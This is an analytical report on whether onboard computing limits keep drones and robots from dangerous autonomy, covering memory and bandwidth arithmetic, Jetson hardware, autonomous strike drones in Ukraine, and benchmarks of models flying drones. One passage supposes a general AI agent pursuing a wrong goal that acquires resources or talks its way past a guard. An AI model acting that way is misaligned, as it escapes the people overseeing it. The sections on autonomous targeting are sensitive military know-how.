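# Do onboard computing limits keep drones, robots and vehicles from dangerous autonomy?

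## What the claim says and why machines run AI on board

Onboard compute means the processors and memory that a drone, robot or vehicle carries and can use without connecting to anything else. It is usually limited. Many small drones carry a module from NVIDIA's Jetson Orin family. The smallest, the Orin Nano, is a circuit board of about 7 by 4.5 centimetres that draws 7 to 25 watts and has at most 8 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, normally run in data centres on much larger equipment. NVIDIA lists one current rack, the GB300 NVL72, as having 72 graphics processors and 20 terabytes of memory. Supermicro, a server maker, gives the operating power of the previous generation of this rack as 125 to 135 kilowatts. That is at least 5,000 times the power of the Orin Nano, and the newer rack has 2,500 times the module's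 memory.

A rack serves many users at once, so flying one drone would not take a whole rack, but the gap between a rack and a drone's onboard computer is still enormous. A safety argument rests on that gap. It holds that a machine that cannot hold a capable model cannot act as a capable agent, so people need not worry much about what it does when nobody is steering. OpenAI used a version of this argument when it agreed to supply models to the Pentagon only through the cloud. Whether the gap makes a drone safe depends on what one fears the drone might do, which the argument as stated does not specify.

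### What a model needs from a chip

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the numbers. Inference means running the trained model on new data, such as a camera frame, to get a label, an answer or a command. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models on their own hardware. A drone maker can therefore put one on a drone without an account with the developer or a connection to its servers.

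Parameters take up memory. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, which fill 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that the intermediate results of a run need another 600 gigabytes. Developers can store these numbers in fewer bytes each, at some risk to quality, but an edge device, meaning a machine that runs AI where it operates, still needs enough memory to hold them.

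A drone also has to lift and power its computing hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that one processor from the GB300 rack draws up to 1,400 watts, or 2,120 including its share of the surrounding equipment. Supplying more power takes a bigger battery, and the added weight shortens the flight. Miller and Lohn add that packaging can multiply a chip's weight by ten. Chips also slow down when they get hot. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report for the Computing Research Association on civilian drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that this causes irregular delays when a drone's margins of stability are thinnest. The hardware may also be lost in a crash. An owner can afford to lose the current Orin Nano developer kit, which launched at $249 according to the technology site tbreak, but a data-centre processor would cost far more than the drone carrying it.

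### Why the computing goes on board anyway

Designers could avoid most of this by leaving the model in a data centre and sending commands by radio, and some do, but this adds delay. According to Butler and colleagues, a delivery drone flying between buildings has to process its sensor data, plan a path and move its motors within milliseconds, and even minor irregularities in timing can destabilise the flight. Liu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenFlyV2* that a drone that has to slow down or hover while it waits for each answer loses the agility that makes it useful.

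Links also fail, and Miller and Lohn mention surgical robots, which can malfunction when a network connection drops. In war, an enemy can jam the signal, tamper with it, use it to locate the soldier who is sending it, or destroy the hub that does the computing for a whole group of machines. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, complained of Western systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". Privacy also leads civilian designers to run AI on the device. iPhones recognise their owner's face on the phone itself, because Apple encrypts the user data that goes to its cloud and so could not run the recognition there.

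Jamming can cut a machine off from human supervision as well as from a remote model, because the same link often carries commands from both. The machine can then do only what its onboard chip allows.

### Three levels of autonomy and three claims

"Autonomy" covers very different abilities, and the hardware they need differs just as much.

Target-level autonomy means recognising, following or striking a target without an operator, within an area or task that people have set. Examples include a camera drone that keeps a cyclist in the frame and an attack drone with a "last-mile" module, a chip that guides the drone to its target by camera after the connection drops. Choussat (2026), in a policy essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, puts the price of such a module at about $500. A person still identifies the target for many of these drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield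 AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* stresses that these drones perform tasks someone has trained them for and cannot adapt to the battlefield without human help.

Mission-level autonomy means planning and adapting a whole mission, including which targets or goals to pursue, without an operator. Delivery fleets are heading this way. Butler and colleagues picture one person supervising fifty drones and stepping in only when a drone meets a situation it hasn't been shown to handle. The closest military example is Russia's V2U drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no components for operator control. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U as selecting targets independently and coordinating with nearby drones by visual markings. It is harder to tell from wreckage how far the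 V2U adapts its mission rather than following a search that people programmed.

General agency means the open-ended planning, tool use and problem solving of the strongest general-purpose models. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, connected Anthropic's model Claude to a toy-sized quadrotor with a forward camera and a height sensor but no obstacle sensors. Claude receives the latest camera frame and sends back a short text command, such as to fly forward 50 centimetres. TechSpot describes a start-up run by Colby Adcock that is adapting commercial AI agents for combat. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned in the same outlet that it would be difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

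The claim about hardware therefore splits into three:

1. The target-level claim: a small machine cannot carry enough computing to find and attack a target by itself.
2. The mission-level claim: it cannot carry enough to plan a mission and change the plan as events unfold, whatever it can do about single targets.
3. The general-agency claim: it cannot carry a model with the open-ended abilities of a frontier model.

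Comparing a drone's module with a data-centre rack supports the general-agency claim but gives very little support to the other two, because a detector that picks out vehicles in a video doesn't need most of a frontier model's capabilities. All three claims also concern machines with no connection to outside computing. Gorpynich's drone, by contrast, has almost no onboard computing, and a frontier model flies it over Wi-Fi.

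The claim also depends on inferring that a machine is safe because it cannot do much, and that inference is weaker than it looks. Autonomy becomes dangerous when a machine does harm and no person can step in soon enough. This can happen through error, misuse or the pursuit of a wrong goal, and a small chip affects each of these differently.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had sent it toward the station, and onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks it had learned to recognise. The drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, adds that investigators found Jetson Orin computers and no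 radio antennas in the wreckage of this and similar attacks. The attack involved both misuse and error, and it required only target-level autonomy. A tighter limit on the chip might have kept such software off the drone. A limit that still let the software run would have meant a worse model and probably more mistakes.

The risk of misuse depends on how much ability the misuser needs. An army that wants to spare its own troops and nearby civilians needs a system that can tell them from targets, but someone who does not care who gets hit can use a crude one. Partly for this reason, Choussat expects disposable drones that can attack civilians autonomously to become relatively cheap. The hardware argument is strongest for wrong goals, where a system works toward something its makers and users never intended. A narrow detector with a badly chosen target class can do terrible damage, but it cannot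 devise a new plan, acquire resources or talk its way past a guard, as a general agent might.

### The 2023 CSET brief

Miller and Lohn made the case for taking hardware limits seriously in August 2023, and their list of constraints is still a good one. Some constraints come from the device: calculations per second, working memory, storage, power, size, weight, and the computing used by everything other than AI. Others come from the model and its task, including the number of parameters, image resolution, the speed the application demands and how many models share the chip. The rest come from the environment and cost. For example, because its processors have to survive radiation, NASA's Perseverance rover uses re-engineered 1990s chips that cost nearly $200,000 each and have less computing power than a smartphone.

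The brief's main example for small drones was YOLOv7, a family of object detectors, or models that draw boxes around things in a picture and name them. The largest version has about 152 million parameters and needs processors that are too big and use too much power for a small drone. The smallest has about 6 million parameters, does about one-sixtieth as many calculations, and could run on a low-power chip. On COCO, a standard set of test photographs, the large version scored about 57% and the small one 38.7%. Miller and Lohn also ran both on a photograph of people and trucks, and the small model made more false detections with less confidence.

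These percentages are mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how accurately it places the boxes and whether it names the objects correctly, across many kinds of object. A score of 38.7% therefore does not mean that the small detector was right 38.7% of the time. The drone's chip was only part of the problem, because the best detector of any size then scored only about 65%, and Miller and Lohn thought that even the large YOLOv7 might be unacceptably poor for use without close human oversight. Training on a narrow task can raise scores considerably. They cite researchers who got YOLO models to nearly 96% at spotting small drones, though they expected smaller versions on moving aircraft to do worse.

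They worried that people would field onboard AI because of laboratory results and then find it unreliable, and they did not offer the limit as a reassurance. They observed that adversaries face the same constraints, but that some "tolerate lower performance", and that an adversary without the best data-centre chips might still compete well in edge applications. Their evidence is thin support for the target-level claim. It shows that a small drone had to use a worse detector, but not that the drone could not attack.

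The brief was more emphatic about language models. The large model OPT-175B needed 16 high-performance processors, and even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, strained a data-centre processor with 16 gigabytes of memory until Miller and Lohn shortened its input. That view is now out of date. NVIDIA (2026) has announced an 8-gigabyte module meant to run compact language and vision-language models, and Liu and colleagues have flown a quadrotor that follows written instructions phrased like speech, using a 1-billion-parameter model that runs entirely on board.

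Only the narrower claim about general agency holds up, and only for now. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* argues that small drones cannot yet carry the most capable general-purpose models, and that systems matching today's frontier are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones if present trends continue.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

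Calculations from a chip's specifications can show which models are too large for its memory, but not how well the models that fit will perform. Measuring performance requires controlled tests that give large and small models the same job. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), for example, reports better results for small, fast models flying the drone from on board than for frontier models reached across a network. Such tests seldom include an enemy or bad weather, however. Compression experiments measure how much ability a model keeps when researchers shrink it, and so how far a limit on memory also limits capability. Measurements of remote links help show whether a machine needs to carry the model at all.

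Machines in the field are the best evidence that something is possible, but much weaker evidence that it works reliably. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports on a Swedish start-up's drone that picks and bombs targets using a small model and no outside communication. Such a demonstration can disprove a claim that something is impossible without showing how often the drone picks the wrong target. Forecasts are the least reliable evidence because they extend recent trends in chips and models into the future. Anyone who wants to write a hardware limit into a contract or treaty still has to rely on them, since such documents are meant to last longer than a generation of chips.

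## Calculating what a chip can run from memory, bandwidth, power and delay

A few short formulas give most of what can be worked out from a chip's specifications: whether a model fits in memory, how fast it can generate text, how much carrying the chip shortens the flight, and how far the drone travels before an answer arrives. The worked example uses NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, the next module up from the Orin Nano. It has 16 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 102.4 gigabytes per second, which is how much data its processors can read from that memory each second. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 25 watts and about 180 grams, including the carrier board that holds its connectors. The example applies the formulas to models with 2, 7 and 27 billion parameters, and to one with a trillion, which represents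 a large data-centre model.

### Memory

The weights of a model fill a predictable amount of memory:

gigabytes for weights = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Multiplying a model's parameter count by the bits used for each parameter, then dividing by 8, gives the size of its weights in bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and nearly fills the Orin NX's memory. Quantization, storing each parameter in fewer bits, reduces this to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Also at 4 bits, the 2-billion-parameter model needs 1 gigabyte, the 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.5, and the trillion-parameter model needs 500, or 31 times what the module has. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take 125 gigabytes, still too much for the module.

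A language model also needs room for a cache. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token so far it stores intermediate results so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens:

bytes of cache = 2 × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model keeps two lists, known as keys and values. A model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers per layer in each list, at two bytes per number, adds about 131 kilobytes of cache per token. This design is common among models of about 8 billion parameters. A thousand-token instruction takes only 0.13 gigabytes, but stored images can take much more. The small vision-language models that Cai and colleagues compared turn one image into 144 tokens to 576 or more. A drone that kept one image per second for ten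 minutes, at 144 tokens each, would need 11 gigabytes of cache, about three times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights.

This matters more for planning a mission than for striking a target, because a planner may need a record of where it has been. Designers can avoid much of the problem by discarding most of the images. *VLA-AN* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that judges its progress by comparing the current view with the first one. A drone could also keep a short written log, which takes far fewer tokens than pictures but loses whatever is left out.

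The model shares memory with the operating system, cameras and flight software. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with half a billion parameters, whose weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte at 4 bits, and their whole system used 5.6 gigabytes. They could not fit their complete software on the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano. The 27-billion-parameter model would leave 2.5 gigabytes of the Orin NX for everything else, which is probably too little for a working drone.

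Some of that overhead is waste, though. NVIDIA reports that the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots and the hardware supplier Connect Tech trimmed their software by up to 15 gigabytes. It also reports that SandStar, a retail company, saved up to 4 gigabytes and moved from the 16-gigabyte Orin NX to the 8-gigabyte version. Careful engineering can make room for a model that is a gigabyte or two too large for a chip's memory, but not for one that is 484 gigabytes too large.

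### Writing speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read from memory all the weights that the token uses. That puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The ceiling for the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 102.4 GB/s ÷ 3.5 GB, or about 29 tokens per second. It is 102 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 7.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The trillion-parameter model would reach only 0.2, even if the memory could hold it.

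Arithmetic seldom limits how fast a model generates text. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA originally rated the Orin NX at 100 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic would take about 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 34 milliseconds, so the processor is idle for most of that time. A faster processor helps a good deal when the model takes in a picture or a long instruction, because the chip can work on many tokens at once for each batch of weights it reads.

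Mixture-of-experts models can generate tokens faster with the same bandwidth. Their designers split much of the network into parts called experts, and a small routing network selects a few for each token. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 32 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the chip then reads 16 gigabytes per token instead of 500, and the maximum speed rises from 0.2 tokens per second to 6.4. The model still requires 500 gigabytes of memory, because the next token may need different experts.

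A model's weights need not all fit in memory. The Orin NX accepts an external solid-state drive, which can easily hold 500 gigabytes. But the four-lane connection that NVIDIA lists for the module carries at most about 8 gigabytes per second, so fetching 16 gigabytes of experts would take at least about two seconds per token. At that rate, a ten-token command would take 20 seconds and a 200-token plan nearly seven minutes. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would reduce the delay somewhat. This is too slow for steering, but a parked ground robot with no urgent task could wait seven minutes for a plan. Slowness therefore keeps very large models off such a machine as much as size does, but it is a weaker barrier because some tasks can wait.

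### Checking the ceiling against a measurement

Wu and colleagues' system turns camera images and a written instruction into points in space for a drone to fly to. They measured the time per token on a 16-gigabyte Orin NX in a 30-watt power mode, using three sizes of model with 4-bit weights. Dividing the size of each model's weights by the module's memory bandwidth gives the shortest time per token that should be possible.

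| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Calculated minimum per token | Measured per token | Measured ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.0 GB | 0.010 s | 0.032 s | 3.3 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 0.015 s | 0.051 s | 3.5 |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 0.034 s | 0.110 s | 3.2 |

The measured times grow almost exactly in proportion to model size, as expected if reading the weights limits speed. But all three models ran at less than a third of the maximum speed the formula allows.

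Wu and colleagues do not explain this gap. A fixed delay per token, such as the time it takes to start each step, would slow the smallest model proportionally the most, but the smallest model did not lose the most speed. Most of the loss therefore seems to grow with model size. Part of it is likely because "4-bit" models average more than 4 bits per weight, since quantization methods store extra scaling factors and often leave some layers at 16 bits. Chips also rarely reach their rated bandwidth in use, and the processor has to unpack 4-bit numbers into a longer format before it can multiply them.

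Software is the other likely major cause of delay. Wu and colleagues report that the Orin NX supports this type of model so poorly that some of the image processing ran on its slow general-purpose processor. When they rewrote the software, the time for one complete decision on the same chip fell from about 4,100 milliseconds to 494. Processing the image went from 2,350 milliseconds to 120, reading the instruction from 550 to 130, and writing the answer from 1,000 to 230. Timing only the first version would have made the module look about eight times slower than it was with better software.

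NVIDIA's product line offers a rougher check of the formula. Its forthcoming T3000 module does 865 trillion 4-bit operations per second and the larger T5000 does 2,070 trillion, but both have a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second, and NVIDIA says their performance on language and vision-language models is similar. So the formula gives a sound upper limit but poorly predicts the speed a particular team will get.

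### Flight time

The computer's power draw and its weight both shorten a flight, the weight by raising the flight power in this formula:

flight time = battery energy ÷ (flight power + computing power)

Suppose a 1-kilogram quadrotor has a 70-watt-hour battery and needs 150 watts to hover. Without an AI computer, it can stay up for 28 minutes. The Orin NX adds 25 watts and 180 grams. With the same rotors, hovering power rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so 18% more weight raises hovering power by about 28%, to 192 watts. With the computer's 25 watts, the total comes to 217 watts and the flight time drops to 19 minutes. The added weight accounts for about six of the nearly nine minutes lost, and the computer's power draw for the rest.

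On a drone this small, reducing the computer's weight therefore saves more flight time than reducing its power draw. Wu and colleagues got the added mass of their Orin NX down to about 80 grams, which would give the example drone nearly 22 minutes of flight. A bigger aircraft loses little flight time. A 5-kilogram drone that hovers for 30 minutes on 800 watts, for example, would lose less than two and a half minutes to a computer that adds the full 180 grams and 25 watts.

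Model size has little effect on any of this as long as the module stays the same, because the Orin NX weighs the same and draws at most its set power whichever model it runs. Size matters when a model requires different hardware. Holding the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would take four of NVIDIA's T5000 modules, which have 128 gigabytes of memory each. NVIDIA's *Jetson Modules* page lists this family at 40 to 130 watts per module, so four could draw 520 watts, more than three times what the small quadrotor uses to hover.

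### Delay

While a drone waits for an answer it keeps moving:

distance travelled blind = speed × latency

Latency is the delay between sensing something and acting on it. A machine moving at 10 metres per second travels 4.9 metres during the 494-millisecond decision that Wu and colleagues achieved, and farther if the model generates a longer answer. The table below shows how far the quadrotor from the previous example would fly while a model generated ten tokens, excluding the time to process the image. The distances for 2 and 7 billion parameters use measured times per token, and the distance for 27 billion uses a time scaled up from the 7-billion measurement.

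| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Speed ceiling | Flight time | Distance flown during a ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 GB | 102 tokens/s | 19 min | 3 m |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 29 tokens/s | 19 min | 11 m |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB, barely fits | 7.6 tokens/s | 19 min | 42 m |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB, does not fit | 0.2 tokens/s | needs other hardware | none possible from memory |

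Models with less optimised software take longer to respond. On the same module, Cai and colleagues measured delays of 2.8 seconds for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 7.6 seconds for the slowest of the small models they tried. A machine moving at 10 metres per second would travel 28 and 76 metres in those times. They used the same formula to argue against running the model in a data centre, because they estimated that a round trip over a slow field radio would take roughly ten seconds, during which a machine would travel 10 metres even at walking pace.

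A drone can keep watching for obstacles while its language model works, so "blind" overstates the danger. In Wu and colleagues' system, a separate program monitors a depth camera and steers the drone around obstacles. Cai and colleagues kept the language model out of the control loop entirely. An image network checks the scene ten times a second and sends the language model a short description of any new kind of object. The language model takes about 0.8 seconds to determine whether such objects move and how much room to give them, and the drone stores the decision for next time. In 20 simulated flights through a town, the stored decisions covered every object, and the language model never ran after start-up. The delay formula applies only to decisions that must wait for a large model, and engineers can make those rare.

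### What current modules offer, and how they have changed

The Orin NX is near the lower end of what manufacturers sell for robots and drones. The prices below are per module for orders of at least a thousand, from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*, published in July 2026. The Orin Nano 2's bandwidth and power come from ServeTheHome. The other specifications come from NVIDIA, except for the Orin NX's weight and the figures for the Intel NUC 13 Pro, a miniature PC that Cai and colleagues considered for their drone.

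| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Weight or size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 70 × 45 mm | $399 |
| Jetson Orin Nano 2 (due early to mid-2027) | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 15–40 W | same as Orin Nano | not announced |
| Jetson Orin NX | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | about 180 g with carrier board | $999 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 100 × 87 mm | $2,999 |
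| Jetson T3000 (due early 2027) | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | about half the T5000's | about half the T5000's | not announced |
| Jetson T5000 (AGX Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 100 × 87 mm | $4,999 |
| Intel NUC 13 Pro | buyer's choice | depends on memory fitted | over 40 W | 256 g without case | varies |

Cai and colleagues rejected the Intel machine because it was heavier than the Orin NX, used more power and lacked the specialised circuits that speed up AI arithmetic. Wu and colleagues ruled out the Thor family for small drones because of its weight, though it suits bigger machines such as humanoid robots.

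These specifications have changed at very different rates. NVIDIA's small module of about 2020, the Jetson Xavier NX, has the same 70-by-45-millimetre outline as today's Orin NX. From the older module to the newer one, advertised arithmetic speed rose more than sevenfold, from 21 trillion operations per second to 157 trillion. Maximum power doubled from 20 watts to 40, while bandwidth rose only 1.7-fold, from 59.7 gigabytes per second to 102.4. Memory did not change, as NVIDIA has sold both modules with 8 or 16 gigabytes. The entry-level Orin Nano 2 will still have 8 gigabytes when it arrives in 2027.

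On large modules, bandwidth has grown more slowly than memory, power or arithmetic speed. The standard AGX Xavier had 32 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 136.5 gigabytes per second and a maximum power of 30 watts. The T5000 has four times the memory and more than four times the maximum power, but only twice the bandwidth. Its advertised arithmetic speed is about 65 times higher, but this overstates the improvement because the figure of 2,070 trillion operations per second counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. For 8-bit operations without skipping, NVIDIA gives 517 trillion per second, about 16 times the AGX Xavier's 32 trillion.

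A chip's advertised operations per second can rise without raising the limit on how fast it can write text. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Module Series Datasheet* (2022) listed the 16-gigabyte Orin NX at 100 trillion operations per second and up to 25 watts. NVIDIA later raised these figures to 157 trillion and 40 watts, but memory bandwidth stayed at 102.4 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA also advertises the Orin Nano 2 as twice as fast at inference as its predecessor, though its bandwidth is only about 18% higher. For a model of the same size, most of any doubling would have to come from processing images and instructions faster, or from getting closer to the bandwidth limit than the older module did. Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest there is plenty of room for the latter.

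Jetson prices have risen. Before July 2026, NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* listed the 16-gigabyte Orin NX at $599, and it now costs $999. The T5000 went from $2,999 to $4,999. NVIDIA gave no reason, but Notebookcheck reports that industry observers suspect the cost of memory. *More memory-driven price rises*, published in early 2026 by the small-computer maker Raspberry Pi, says that some memory parts had more than doubled in cost within a quarter and blames competition from AI data centres for factory capacity. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) cites a notice that NVIDIA is retiring the Xavier modules and some older ones early because their type of memory has become scarce.

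Data centres' demand for memory is making it more expensive to put large models on drones, at least for now. But higher prices do little to stop anyone with a military budget, and memory prices have fallen after past shortages.

### Networks too small for the limits to matter

Object detectors are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the models discussed so far, which have billions of parameters. In *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained 37 detectors, with between 2 and 76 million parameters, to spot five kinds of weed in drone photographs of a soybean field. At 16 bits per parameter, the smallest takes up about 4 megabytes and the largest about 150, which is 1% of the memory of an Orin NX.

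Wang and colleagues then timed a selection of these networks on three Jetson modules. The Orin Nano took roughly 25 to 80 milliseconds per picture, the older AGX Xavier 15 to 40 and the AGX Orin 10 to 20. A machine moving at 10 metres per second travels only about 80 centimetres in the longest of these times. Memory bandwidth accounts for almost none of the delay, since an Orin Nano could read the weights of the largest network in about 1.5 milliseconds. The number of operations did not reliably predict speed either. Networks that produce their final answer directly ran faster than ones that need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes, even with a similar amount of arithmetic.

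More parameters also did not reliably improve detection. The best network, with 38 million parameters, scored 86.9%, while the largest, with 76 million, scored 83.1%. Within the YOLOv11 family, a version with 9 million parameters beat one with 57 million, by 81.0% to 79.2%. These scores count a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by half, a more lenient rule than the one behind the COCO scores that Miller and Lohn cited, so the two sets are not comparable. The pictures were also sharp, taken from about 10 metres up, and showed plants, which do not hide, so the accuracy scores carry over to other subjects less well than the speeds do.

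Once a detector has found an object, tracking it can take even less computing. Cai and colleagues track objects without a neural network by matching each new detection to the nearest earlier object of the same kind within two metres. For control, Wu and colleagues chose not to use a 300-million-parameter neural network that other robot systems use to generate movements. Their drone instead calculates a path by geometry and shifts that path away from nearby obstacles, which is quicker and less likely to produce a random swerve.

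A hardware limit designed around language models would therefore not restrict these programs. If a rule capped a drone's memory at 3.5 gigabytes, the drone could not run the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but the cap would still be more than 20 times the size of the largest weed detector and more than 800 times the size of the smallest. The arithmetic comes close to refuting the target-level claim, because every module in the table is easily large enough for a detector. How accurate the detector would be against real targets remains uncertain.

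We can conclude less from the formulas about missions and general agency, because they start from a number of parameters and contain no term for what a model of that size can do. In August 2026 Deepu Talla, NVIDIA's vice president of robotics and edge AI, told reporters that the frontier models of a year earlier had 600 billion or a trillion parameters, and that the Orin Nano 2 could now deliver the same level of accuracy (Demaitre, 2026, *Jetson Orin Nano 2 doubles inference performance for robotics on the edge*). Eight gigabytes hold at most 16 billion parameters at 4 bits, so a model some 40 to 60 times smaller would have to match their results. Talla was launching a product and, in the remarks that Demaitre quotes, named no test. The claim may well hold for some tasks and fail badly for others, but we cannot refute it by calculating from specifications. We can calculate that a trillion-parameter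 model will not fit in a small drone's memory, but not whether searching a valley for a lost hiker, or changing the plan when fog comes in, takes a trillion parameters or 2 billion.

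## Controlled tests of large and small models flying drones

In 2026, several groups tested whether drone tasks need a large model by giving large and small models the same tasks and counting the successes. Small models did surprisingly well at finding and reaching a target, but badly when a mission required them to combine information and change the plan. Training, delay and the conventional software around the model often mattered as much as its size.

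### A benchmark where the model does all the flying

The broadest comparison is DroneCATS, a set of test flights that the South Korean company NAVER Cloud described in September 2026 in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*. In many drone systems, a vision-language model picks a destination and ordinary software does the rest. In DroneCATS the model makes every decision. At each step it receives the latest picture from the drone's forward camera, an instruction such as "go to the black SUV" and a list of its last five actions. It then returns one of four actions:

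- **Go:** the model gives a point in the picture and a distance, and a simple controller moves the drone up to 3 metres that way.
- **Rotate:** the drone turns on the spot by up to 90 degrees.
- **Think:** the drone hovers, and the model's next answer has to fill in a short written plan before it gives an action.
- **Finished:** the drone hovers and the model reports that it has arrived.

The target starts either in view or behind the drone, and it either stands still or moves. This gives four types of task: approach, search, track, and search and track. A run succeeds if, within five minutes, the model reports arrival while the target is visible and within 5 metres, or 2.5 metres indoors. Ten models each flew 80 simulated episodes twice. Four were closed frontier models, and six were open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including one that NAVER had trained further.

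| Model | Succeeded | Came within range | Reports of arrival per run | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64.4% | 72.5% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 57.5% | 65.0% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.0% | 71.2% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.4% | 40.6% | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31.2% | 32.5% | 12.3 | 0.6 |
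| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 63.1% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.2% | 18.8% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 13.8% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0% | 26.2% | 0 | 0.6 |

Success within the Qwen family rises with every step in size, but the figures for coming within range weaken the support this gives the hardware argument. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got close to the target about as often as Gemini Robotics-ER 2, but only a third of those runs were successes because it seldom reported arrival. The rule for reporting is part of a long set of standing instructions, and the NAVER team found that models which follow such instructions poorly on other tests also tend to leave arrivals unreported. Unreported arrivals explain less of the failure of the two untrained 2-billion-parameter models. They typically started about 16 metres from the target and ended 37 and 78 metres away, so some of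 their close passes were probably luck.

The team then fine-tuned Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a small NVIDIA model, on about 51,000 examples generated from some 3,600 public images with known depth, none of them from the test maps. In most examples, the model had to say where an object was in the picture or how far away it was. In about 13,000, it had to choose an action, and fixed rules determined the right one. "Finished" was right only if the target was within 5 metres, filled at least 5% of the picture and extended into its lower third. Success rose from 0% to 31.2%. The share of runs in which the drone came within range rose much less, from 26.2% to 32.5%, so the training mainly taught the model to stop near the target and report it.

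The scoring also favours models that report arrival often, because one correct report counts as a success and wrong reports are not penalised. The tuned model averaged 12 reports per run, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 2.5. A machine that took an irreversible action at its first report, such as a drone dropping a parcel, would have a lower success rate than these percentages.

### Real flights and the cost of delay

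NAVER also flew five of the models on a DJI Tello, a small quadrotor, in two indoor rooms. The still targets included a water bottle and an egg. The moving ones included a toy plane, a second drone and a person carrying a laptop sleeve.

| Model | Still targets, of 10 | Moving targets, of 10 | All 20 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | 0 | 45% |
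| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The tuned model leads Gemini by 11 flights to 9, a difference far too small to show which one flies better. The 5 to 0 split on following moving targets is more informative, because a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good at it.

The NAVER team attribute Gemini's failures to delay, although the targets moved at only 0.15 metres per second, about a tenth of walking pace. Delay can matter even at that speed because the drone makes only one short move per answer. Near the target, the controller limits that move to 0.9 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds. Gemini took 3.5 seconds to answer in simulation, so a full cycle lasts at least 5 seconds, and a target heading straight away covers 0.75 metres in that time. The drone therefore gains 15 centimetres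 per cycle, and a slow video link can easily cancel that gain. With the tuned model, a cycle takes about 2 seconds and the drone gains nearly 60 centimetres.

So Gemini's zero comes largely from having a slow model control the drone alone. Ordinary tracking software on the drone could follow the target between the model's answers and remove much of this disadvantage.

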